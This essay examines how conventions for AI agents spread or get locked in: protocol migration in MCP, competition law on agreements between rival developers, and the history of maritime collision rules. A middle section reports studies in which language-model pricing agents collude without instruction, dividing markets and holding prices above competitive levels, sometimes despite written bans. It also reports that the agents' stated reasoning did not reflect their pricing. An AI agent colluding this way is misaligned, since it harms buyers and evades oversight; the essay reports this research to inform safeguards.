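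In the model's terms, these converters preserve nearly all the benefit of the old network, so GitHub could gain by moving first. IPv6 and DNSSEC gave early adopters no comparable gain. The breaking changes in MCP and A2A show that companies can replace a technical standard quickly when converters are good and each company benefits from its own move. They are weaker evidence about a rule that costs one side money.

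The old MCP is also still in use. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that clients built with the official TypeScript library use the old opening exchange unless the developer chooses otherwise. On the day of the release, Anthropic was still adding support to its own products, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An earlier change was also slow. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* cites a finding that only 95 of 341 clients supported MCP's newer way of carrying messages in August 2025, about five months after its introduction. It also cites research on the programming language Java, where most users of popular libraries stayed on one version. The model predicts this when a converter makes it easy to keep using the old version.

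Whether change gets harder depends partly on growth. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls had reached 98 times their January level. If use keeps growing at near that rate, most future users will be newcomers who can start with the latest version, but there will be far more software to convert if the maintainers later discover a mistake. The maintainers say they don't intend to make breaking changes the norm, and the new twelve-month rule, which replaced a system with no formal policy, will slow the removal of bad features as well as good ones.

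### Agents that can read a new specification

AI agents may be able to read a new specification and rewrite their own connectors to match it, which earlier software couldn't do. That would make moving much cheaper. But firms in the model get stuck even though moving costs nothing, because each needs the others to move too, so cheaper programming alone wouldn't free them.

It would help much more if agents could use both standards. An agent that reads two specifications and switches between them depending on whom it is dealing with is a nearly perfect converter. A shop could then adopt a better message format on its own without losing customers. Agora, the system in which agents write protocol documents for each other, already works a little like this.

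But writing the code is only part of the work. Sun writes that "Protocol migrations rarely fail because of code" and blames the difficulty of moving live traffic safely. A bank would still have to test a connector that its agent wrote, check it for security flaws and decide who pays if it sends money to the wrong place. Changes to the tools can also cause failures. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) attributes many errors on deployed MCP servers to compatibility conflicts that arose as the servers changed, and finds that their tools have tended to become more numerous and complicated.

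Rules of conduct are harder to convert than formats. An agent can read prices in two formats, but it can't treat the same price as both binding and open to withdrawal. If the two sides merely misunderstand each other, a standard field stating how long a price stands would work as a converter. But if a market settles on the confirmation rule, sellers have reason to keep it however easily their agents could switch, and they would gain nothing from a converter.

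### Whether trained habits are harder to change

David's account of typists raises another worry. Connectors are like typewriters, which manufacturers could alter cheaply, and trained models are like the typists who had learned to use them. If models learn to accept the first offer, for example, companies may find it easier to design markets around that habit than to remove it. Protocol designers already take models' strengths into account. MCP's maintainers replaced hidden sessions with visible labels, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes from one tool to the next, and found that this often worked better. This change is harmless, but a similar one could entrench a habit that costs buyers money.

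A developer can update all its agents at once, whereas each typist in the government's test had to be retrained separately. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers update models frequently, so the models' weaknesses shift within months. Sometimes a change in instructions is enough, as when a short written principle led models from different developers to make the same safe choice in the animal game.

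Still, habits are harder to inspect than formats. A proposed change to the MCP standard now can't become final until the official test suite includes a matching scenario, which software either passes or fails. A developer that tells its agents to wait for every final offer would need to watch thousands of negotiations to learn how often they obey, and the agents might behave differently in another language or with a new counterpart. New models may also learn old habits from records of earlier agents' dealings, and companies can keep using old models for years. Trained habits will therefore probably be cheaper to change than typists' habits were, but changing them will probably be slower and less certain than changing formats. No study has yet compared the two directly.

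For formats, live servers should provide the deciding evidence. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* tracks which version the same servers support over time, and researchers could track the flawed registration method in the same way. If most independently run servers have dropped it by the end of 2027 without pressure from a large platform, switching is easy. If it disappears only where a few large hosts or AI developers refuse to accept it, agent protocols will have followed the same path as HTTPS. If it remains common after its official removal, there will be a much stronger case for getting such choices right at the start.

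To test whether habit keeps a poor rule in place, researchers could take agents from several developers that already share a poor rule on offers, publish a better one, and measure how many deals follow it after a week of new instructions and again after the next model update. They should test one replacement that benefits everybody and another that costs sellers money. If agents quickly adopt the first but not the second, the main obstacle is the sellers' interests. If they fail to adopt even the first, the obstacle is habit, and developers would have to remove it in training before a new rule could spread.

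## When agreement between rivals breaks competition law

If no company gains by abandoning a poor rule on its own, the obvious remedy is for rivals to agree on a better one and switch together. Competition law makes this risky because agreements between competitors attract close scrutiny. An understanding between engineers in a working group can count as an agreement, just as a signed contract can.

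Such an agreement can do harm in two ways. The companies may compete less with each other, for example by agreeing that none of their agents will be the first to offer a discount. They may also shut out an outsider, such as a small developer whose agents can't get a certificate that every large shop demands.

### What American courts have punished

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts judge most agreements between rivals by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever reasons the companies give. Private parties who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

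*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) began when the American Gas Association twice refused its seal of approval to a ceramic burner for heating buildings. The association's members included companies that made competing burners, and gas utilities that would not supply gas to unapproved burners. The burner's maker alleged that the association's tests weren't objective and that competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described an illegal conspiracy, and let the case go ahead.

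The buyer's agent in the tent prototype won't deal with suppliers that lack a valid credential, which is sensible for one buyer. But if all the large retailers agreed to do the same, and their own association issued the credentials, a supplier that failed an unfair test would have much the same complaint as Radiant Burners. Since 1985, courts have condemned fewer boycotts automatically, reserving that treatment mainly for groups that control something their competitors need. A credential required to sell to most of the market could well be something competitors need.

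*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned an official interpretation of the society's safety code for boilers. The company that dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low had a vice-president on the relevant subcommittee. The vice-president and the subcommittee's chair arranged for the society to receive a question about the code, and the chair drafted the reply. It implied that cut-offs with a time delay, which Hydrolevel sold, were unsafe, and the dominant company's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying them. The Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. A foundation that hosts an agent protocol could face the same problem if a maintainer used an official answer about the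 specification to discredit a competitor of the maintainer's employer.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code, which many local governments adopted as law, should permit plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe signed up 230 new members, paid for them to attend the meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity, and a plastic-pipe maker kept its award of $3.8 million in damages, which the law tripled. This tactic is harder to use at the IETF, which decides by the quality of objections rather than by counting votes.

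Congress reduced the antitrust risk for some standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time pays only actual damages if it loses. The Act does not protect agreements to fix prices or divide markets. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The IETF can make a good case that it meets most of these requirements, while AAIF's case is weaker because eight companies control its board.

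The Act's protection from triple damages does not cover the companies that take part in a standards body. If several developers used an IETF working group to exclude a competitor, the IETF might escape triple damages, but the developers would not.

### Europe's conditions for a safe standard

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat a standard-setting agreement as normally safe if it meets four conditions:

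1. Any competitor affected by the standard can take part in setting it.
2. The procedure for adopting the standard is transparent.
3. Nobody has to comply with the standard.
4. Anyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agreement that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the companies then have to consider its actual effects on competition. The conditions don't protect a standard used as cover for fixing prices.

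Conventions in Lewis's sense fit the third condition well, because agents follow them without being forced to. Competition law is a bigger obstacle to rules that need enforcement, such as a rule against inventing rival bids. Developers would want penalties for breaking that rule, and penalties would take the agreement outside the Commission's safe conditions.

### The smog case and the emissions-cleaning case

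Two cases from the car industry show what happens when rivals agree on how well to behave. By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's severe smog to car exhaust. American carmakers responded with a joint programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free. They presented this as cooperation on a public problem.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls, agreeing that no company would gain an advantage by publicising or fitting a device before the others. According to the complaint, they could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a device that recycles fumes from the engine's crankcase, and some companies were willing, but they agreed to wait until 1963.

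The complaint also alleged that the carmakers told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which meant 1966 cars would need controls. The carmakers then found they could fit their own by 1966.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so these claims never went to trial. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of technical information. It also required them to license the relevant patents to others without royalties and limited their joint statements to regulators about emissions standards.

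The European case ended in fines. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car with a larger tank can inject more before the driver has to refill. From 2009 to 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each therefore knew that the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made that possible.

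In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part. This was the first cartel the Commission had found that restricted only technical development, with no agreement on prices, output or customers. The Commission lowered the fines partly because the case was new, but a developer that did something similar now would be unlikely to get the same discount.

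The Commission also told the companies that they could lawfully standardise the tank's filler opening, discuss the quality of AdBlue and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. The filler opening resembles a message format, since everyone gains if any pump fits any car. The companies should have competed on tank size.

For agents, much depends on whether a rule sets a minimum or a maximum level of human oversight. Developers could agree that their agents will always ask a human before paying more than $9,100, and leave each other free to set a lower limit. If they agreed that none would set a lower limit, because more interruptions would annoy customers, they would be doing roughly what the German carmakers did.

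### Which conventions are risky

| | Example | Legal risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Message formats** | A field that states how long a price stands | Low | Shutting out a rival from the design or the licence |
| **Safety conduct** | Agents identify themselves, or ask a human before large payments | Low to moderate | Agreeing not to exceed the rule, or refusing to deal with those outside the scheme |
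| **Conduct that touches price** | Selling agents match any lower quote | High | Weaker competition between sellers |

A rule on when an offer binds could fall into a lower or higher category, depending on who agrees to what. A field where each seller states its own terms is a message format. A default that buyers and sellers draft together and any company may change is also fairly easy to defend. But an agreement among competing sellers never to make firm offers would remove something that buyers value. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers interest-free short-term credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price-fixing, even though each wholesaler still set its own prices.

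A rule that selling agents must match lower quotes can discourage price cuts, even though it sounds good for buyers. Suppose that Cascade and Summit can each supply an order for 100 tents at a cost of $80 a tent, and both quote $92. Each has an even chance of winning the order, so its expected profit is half of $1,200, or $600. If Cascade cuts its price to $90 and Summit doesn't respond, Cascade wins the order and makes $1,000. Summit then has a reason to undercut Cascade, and the price should fall towards $80.

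Now suppose the sellers agree that their agents will instantly match any lower quote that a buyer can prove. If Cascade cuts its price to $90, so does Summit, and each again has an even chance of making the sale. Cascade's expected profit would fall from $600 to $500, so its agent leaves the price at $92. The buyer may pay almost $1,200 more than it would have in a price war, even though both sellers promise to match any competitor.

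It is usually lawful for a single shop to promise to match its rivals' prices, and shops run by people often do. An agreement between rivals to match prices is more dangerous when AI agents carry it out, because they can match a price cut within seconds, before the first seller has gained any customers from it.

An agreement to reveal floor prices to each other could also hurt buyers. If Cascade would go as low as $84 but learns that Summit can't go below $88, it can stop at $87.99. Without that knowledge, its agent might have offered $85 to be safe.

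Sellers can break competition law without speaking to each other directly. *Eturas* (2016), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, involved Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same online booking system. The system's administrator messaged them to announce a 3% cap on discounts, then built the cap into the software. The court held that national judges could presume an agency had joined an illegal agreement if it knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself from it. An AI developer could put competing shops in a similar position by supplying them with selling agents that all follow the same matching rule.

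### Agents that divide a market by themselves

If agents stop competing without being told to, as in IMDA's example of pricing agents, there is no agreement between people for a court to punish. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested what could prevent this. In their game, two language models run rival companies that make the same two goods. Each round, they choose how much of each good to produce, and a good's price falls as its total output rises. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes on their plans. Collusion here means dividing the market, with each company concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival.

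Figures in the 2024 study they built on, by Ryan Lin and colleagues, show why dividing the market is tempting. Each of two companies can make one good for 40 a unit and another for 50, and each has the lower cost for a different good. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity of that good. If the companies compete, the lower-cost producer of each good makes about 46.7 units and the other makes about 26.7. The price is then about 63.3, and each company earns 1,444 a round from the two goods. If each makes only the good it produces more cheaply, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800. That is 356 more a round for each company, while buyers get fewer goods at higher prices.

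Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. They ran 90 games under each of three conditions: no rules about collusion, a written ban in the agents' instructions, or a public rulebook that a separate program enforced. The program checked the companies' output for signs of market division and could issue warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, a suspension. Companies that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced later penalties.

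| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games with severe collusion** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Games with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average collusion on a scale from 0 to 4** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings by making it costly. For this to work, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. With the figures above, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which outweighs a gain of 356 if the chance of being fined is above about 56%. With a 75% fine, the chance only has to be above about 26%.

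Publishing the penalties wasn't enough, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines. The result also somewhat overstates how well the rulebook worked. The program punished much the same patterns that the researchers then counted as collusion, so agents could improve their score by spreading production across both goods, whether or not buyers gained. Total profits fell by about 16%, but some of that drop came from the fines themselves.

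The experiment does not show how well Anthropic's constitution would work either, because the written ban was only text in a prompt, whereas Anthropic also uses its constitution in training. But it gives developers reason to doubt that adding a line of instructions will restrain selling agents.

### What newer experiments add

High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that an enforced cartel needs a threat that if one agent undercuts the other, the other will cut its own prices enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Agents can also charge too much because they have misread their market, and that problem needs a different remedy. Some evidence does suggest such a threat. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

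*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which replacing agents disrupted collusion but didn't benefit customers. In three of five markets with two sellers, the agents came to hold prices in a range from roughly the midpoint between the competitive and monopoly levels to a little above monopoly. The researchers then continued each of these three markets for ten more periods in three versions. Both sellers stayed in that range in all 30 periods when the researchers kept both agents, in 9 when they replaced one, and in 1 when they replaced both. But the new agents began with prices even higher than a monopolist would charge.

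The number and type of competitors seem to matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three language-model agents that valued future profits charged 36% more than the competitive price, while four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more. Prices also stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced an older kind of learning program that couldn't interpret the model's signals. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairing language models from different developers did not reliably prevent collusion, so agents from rival developers may be more alike than they seem.

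Ordinary business practices could make the problem worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improving agents' instructions made their collusion more stable, and that it carried over to markets the agents hadn't seen. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. The same messaging that helps agents settle who confirms an order can also help sellers keep prices up. Collusion in that auction also rose under pressure from an authority figure and fell under a regulator's oversight.

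A regulator also cannot rely on the reasons agents give. The survey describes another experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level. Investigators would need to test how an agent responds when a competitor cuts its price.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

A company with enough market power can shut out rivals without making an agreement with anyone. EU law separately prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and the European Commission is investigating whether Meta did so on its messaging service, WhatsApp. According to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026), the investigation began in December 2025, after Meta adopted a policy of blocking other companies' AI assistants.

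Meta later offered its rivals access for a fee. Teresa Ribera, who heads competition policy at the Commission, said the fee was too high for rivals to stay in business on WhatsApp. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Kelvin Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

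The order is temporary, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. Its reason for acting early resembles the argument about lock-in. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) quotes Ribera as saying that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

The case matters for conventions because a platform can exclude competitors by setting a rule of conduct that only its own agent can easily follow. For example, it might admit only agents that use its identity system and call this a security measure. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* notes that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out. A platform with a real security problem could still succeed with such an argument, but it would probably have to prove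 the problem exists. Like the Digital Markets Act, the order covers access, not conduct.

### The call for an exemption

American officials have said more in 2026 about cooperation between AI companies than about how those companies' agents behave. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

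Supporters of an exemption say that legal uncertainty already prevents useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors' institute advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, gives the example of distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this covertly. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to stop it.

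Congress has dealt with this kind of fear before. In 2014 the two agencies said antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement couldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, and in 2015 Congress added an exemption for this sharing.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill for AI in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about certain serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or use if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators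 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development together and for legal permission to do so. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Within a week, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money, but they don't object to any company slowing down on its own. The court will have to consider whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. Its answer could also affect developers that announce, one after another, that they will adopt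 a common rule for agents.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The carmakers' smog programme supports this suspicion, since they too described their cooperation as a public service.

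Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room under existing law than the debate suggests.

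Safety is nevertheless a weak defence in court once an agreement restricts competition. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead also points out that firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties would make a pact between developers more effective, but they are also evidence of an agreement.

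The Senate bill would do little for most conventions between agents. It might cover a shared rule that an agent must always obey its operator's command to stop, because one of the listed risks is that people lose the ability to disable an AI system. A rule on when an offer binds, or on whether agents may bluff, involves none of the listed risks. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing and boycotts in the part on sharing information, but it has no such provision for agreed limits on how companies use AI, even though opponents have more to fear from those limits.

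For ordinary conventions, a business review letter seems a better fit. Just Security objects that the procedure often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security threat, but a few months is a modest delay for a rule that may last for years. However, a letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and developers would still be wary of attaching penalties to the rule. Felstead's cleanest solution for a pause, a statute that binds every developer, would work for conduct too. Rivals wouldn't need to agree to follow the rule, so complying with it wouldn't be a conspiracy.

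## How collision rules at sea went from custom to binding law

In 1840, an English corporation wrote down the customs that merchant ships followed to avoid collisions. Such rules became binding across most of the world's shipping only in 1977, through a dedicated treaty.

### From seamen's custom to a treaty

Sailing ships had long followed customs about which ship should give way, mostly depending on the wind. These customs didn't help when two steamships met, because a steamship could travel in any direction whatever the wind. The first rules for steamships were local. Kemp (*The Colregs and the Princess Alice*, 2007) notes that ships kept to the left in the Mersey and to the right in the Thames. A House of Commons committee proposed general rules in 1831, but according to Irish Waterways History's *The rules of the road* (2019), nobody adopted them.

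In 1840 Trinity House, the corporation that runs England's lighthouses, issued rules for the whole United Kingdom. As du Port explains in *Yachting Monthly*, Trinity House drew on common practice, including rules that Admiral Lord Howe had written in 1776. Steamships had to keep to the right in narrow channels. When two ships met in open water, both had to turn right, which sailors called the larboard helm rule. Howe had wanted only one ship to turn.

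After several fatal collisions, a member of parliament asked in February 1841 whether the government would legislate. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Henry Labouchere, the minister for trade, replied that most steamship owners had already adopted Trinity House's rules and that foreign ships could join by "general consent". He said that the rules for sailing ships and for carriages rested on custom alone, and that courts would punish careless breaches anyway. People who favour voluntary rules for AI agents make much the same case today.

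Parliament legislated five years later anyway. Kemp writes that the Act of 1846 gave Trinity House's rules the force of law, while the U.S. Naval Institute (1981) says it let the Crown issue regulations.

The larboard helm rule was still a bad rule after it became binding. Two ships might be about to pass safely, each to the right of the other. If one captain thought they were too close and turned right, as the rule required, while the other saw no danger and held course, the first ship would cut across the second one's path. Kemp calls the rule "lethal" in such cases, yet it stayed in force for British ships for 23 years.

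Britain and France brought in similar new rules in 1863 and sent a copy to other maritime countries. The United States passed its version in April 1864, and by the end of that year more than thirty countries had adopted the rules without a treaty. Each government enacted much the same text because its ships were safer if the foreign ships they met followed it too.

The new rules required both ships to turn only when they met head-on. But the drafters dropped the rule about keeping right in narrow channels, which had worked well. In 1876 a committee recommended restoring it, but the government still hadn't done so by 3 September 1878, when the coal ship *Bywell Castle* met the paddle steamer *Princess Alice* at a bend in the Thames. One captain turned right and the other turned left, and about 600 people died in the collision. Kemp suggests that the missing rule might have changed the second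 captain's decision, though nobody can know. Britain restored the rule in 1880.

American courts exposed inconsistencies in the next version of the rules, so Congress authorised delegates to an international conference, which met in Washington in October 1889. The delegates agreed on a revised text that made whistle signals compulsory when a ship changed course. Congress enacted it in 1890, but amendments delayed it from taking effect until 1 July 1897. Even then, Hansard records an MP asking whether all the countries at the conference had agreed to it. The Merchant Service Guild, which represented captains and officers, protested that the new rules would cause disasters.

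Later conferences adapted the rules to new technology, including radar in 1960. The current version, the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), dates from a London conference in October 1972 and was the first to have its own treaty. It took effect on 15 July 1977, once at least 15 countries with 65% of the world's merchant fleet had joined. It is easier to amend than most treaties because a change takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the member countries object.

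The United States shows how long differences can last without such a treaty. It had one set of rules for all its waters in 1864, but separate rules for the high seas, the Great Lakes, the western rivers and other inland waters developed from 1885. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a ship could come under three conflicting sets of rules on its way to the open sea. The Coast Guard drafted unified inland rules in the 1960s, but some groups strongly opposed them, and Congress did not pass a unified law until 1980.

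### Two ships on crossing courses

Ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west, in clear weather and open water. Both have engines and travel at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour). Each is three nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so both will reach it in 15 minutes. A's officer can recognise the danger because B stays in the same compass direction, north-east, while getting closer.

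Rule 15 of the COLREGs requires the ship that has the other on its right to keep clear and, if possible, avoid crossing in front. B is on A's right, so A must keep clear. At night the officers can tell this from the lights. Every ship carries a red light on its left side and a green one on its right, so A's officer sees red and B's officer sees green.

Rule 8 requires A to act early and obviously. If A turns 45 degrees to the right at once, it will pass about 1.6 nautical miles behind B. If it makes the same turn ten minutes later, the gap shrinks to just over half a mile. An immediate turn of only 5 degrees would leave about 340 metres, less than the length of the largest container ships, and B's officer might not notice the turn. Under Rule 8, A should therefore make a change big enough for B to see, rather than a series of small ones.

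Under Rule 17, B must keep its course and speed. If B turned 45 degrees to the left just as A turned 45 degrees to the right, they would be heading straight for each other. B may act once it is clear that A isn't doing enough, though it should avoid turning left if it can. When the ships are so close that A can't prevent a collision alone, B must act.

These rules can't cover every situation. A third ship might block A's turn, or the water to the right might be shallow. Under Rule 2, following the other rules doesn't excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". The rule also allows a ship to break the other rules to avoid immediate danger.

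Good seamanship works less well as a substitute for a clear rule. Kemp points out that it was the only real guidance the captains had in 1878, and that it supported several different courses of action. Ships had kept right in the Thames until 1863, but those going upstream also usually gave way to those coming down, and those going against the tide tried to stay out of the main current. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise ask their agents to use judgment in cases the rules don't cover. The *Princess Alice* collision suggests that two sensible agents could still make incompatible choices if no rule covered the ordinary case.

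### Which parts are arbitrary

If every country swapped left with right and red with green throughout the COLREGs, ships would be just as safe. The passing side and the colours of the lights are therefore conventions in Lewis's sense. The Mersey and the Thames had opposite rules, and both could work as long as each ship stayed on one river.

Other parts of the rules could not be reversed without making them worse. A rule to turn late and slightly would be worse than Rule 8 even if everyone followed it. Ships with engines usually give way to those that are fishing or can't steer properly, because the ship that can turn more easily should do so. It also matters whether a rule has one ship turn or both, as the larboard helm rule showed.

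Ships that meet head-on must still both turn right, and Kemp considers this dangerous. Nobody has found a better rule, so governments have tried to prevent such meetings by giving ships one-way lanes. The lanes in the Dover Strait began as a voluntary scheme in 1967, and the COLREGs later required ships using them to follow the direction of traffic. The strait had 60 collisions between 1956 and 1960, but only 16 in a similar period twenty years later.

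When the paths of two powered ships cross, Rule 15 makes the ship with the other on its right give way, so it has to take a longer route. But a ship will have others on its right about as often as on its left, so no owner has much reason to lobby for the opposite rule. A large retailer has more reason to lobby over the rule on when an offer binds, because it mostly sells and would gain from a rule that favours sellers.

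### How countries and courts enforce the rules

Individual countries, rather than an international police force, enforce the COLREGs. Each country makes the rules part of its own law and applies them to ships that fly its flag. After a collision on the high seas, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country can prosecute an officer. This weakens enforcement because owners can choose where to register their ships, and some flag states are stricter than others.

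Countries can also enforce the rules against foreign ships in their own waters. Britain's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (reproduced in the Irish Statute Book) applied to every foreign ship within British jurisdiction. A later British order, *Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea and as to Signals of Distress*, extended the rules to listed countries' ships outside British waters, with the consent of those countries' governments.

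Owners also have reason to comply because they may have to pay for a collision. The Law Reform Commission's *Merchant Shipping Act 1894* explains that, under the 1894 law, if breaking a rule caused damage, courts had to treat this as the "wilful default" of the person in charge of the deck, unless it was shown that circumstances had made it necessary to depart from the rule.

Countries also had different ways of dividing the losses when both ships were at fault. i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume II* traces efforts to agree on one method back to a congress in Antwerp in 1885. Those efforts led to a convention, signed in Brussels in 1910, that makes each ship pay in proportion to its fault. If a court can't work out the proportions, the ships share the loss equally.

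If a court finds ship A 80% at fault for a collision that did $1 million of damage to A and $4 million to ship B, A's owner must bear 80% of the $5 million total, or $4 million. A's owner has already lost $1 million, so it pays B's owner $3 million. If the court split the loss equally, A's owner would pay $1.5 million. Britain changed from equal to proportional shares in 1911, but American courts kept equal shares until 1975.

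American courts also treat the ship itself as the wrongdoer, so a victim can have it seized to pay the claim even if its owner is abroad and hard to sue (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938). An AI agent has no physical body to seize, so if nobody can trace its owner, the victim may have no one to collect from unless the agent had to post a deposit or carry insurance before it could trade.

### The code for ships without crews

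In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the COLREGs, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, known as the MASS Code. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses a late draft, calls it the first global framework for such ships.

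The code has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out how it should become binding:

1. From December 2026, IMO plans how to collect experience with the voluntary code.
2. In 2028, it starts writing the mandatory version.
3. By 1 July 2030, it adopts that version.
4. On 1 January 2032, the mandatory code takes effect.

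The 2032 date may be too optimistic. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The group that drafted the timetable admitted that 2032 was ambitious.

The text that IMO (2026) published in July holds autonomous ships to the COLREGs instead of separate collision rules, and gives them no privilege over conventional ships. If ship A had no crew, it would still have to give way to B, and B's officer wouldn't need to learn a new rule. Sharing one set of rules makes sense while most ships have crews, as it would for AI agents that deal with people as well as with each other.

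Rules written for human judgment are harder to apply to software. The COLREGs require a look-out "by sight and hearing", and lawyers have debated whether cameras and microphones are enough. Software also follows the ordinary practice of seamen only as far as its developers have built it in. IMO's main answer is to keep a person responsible. Every autonomous ship should have a human master, on board or ashore, who can intervene when necessary. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

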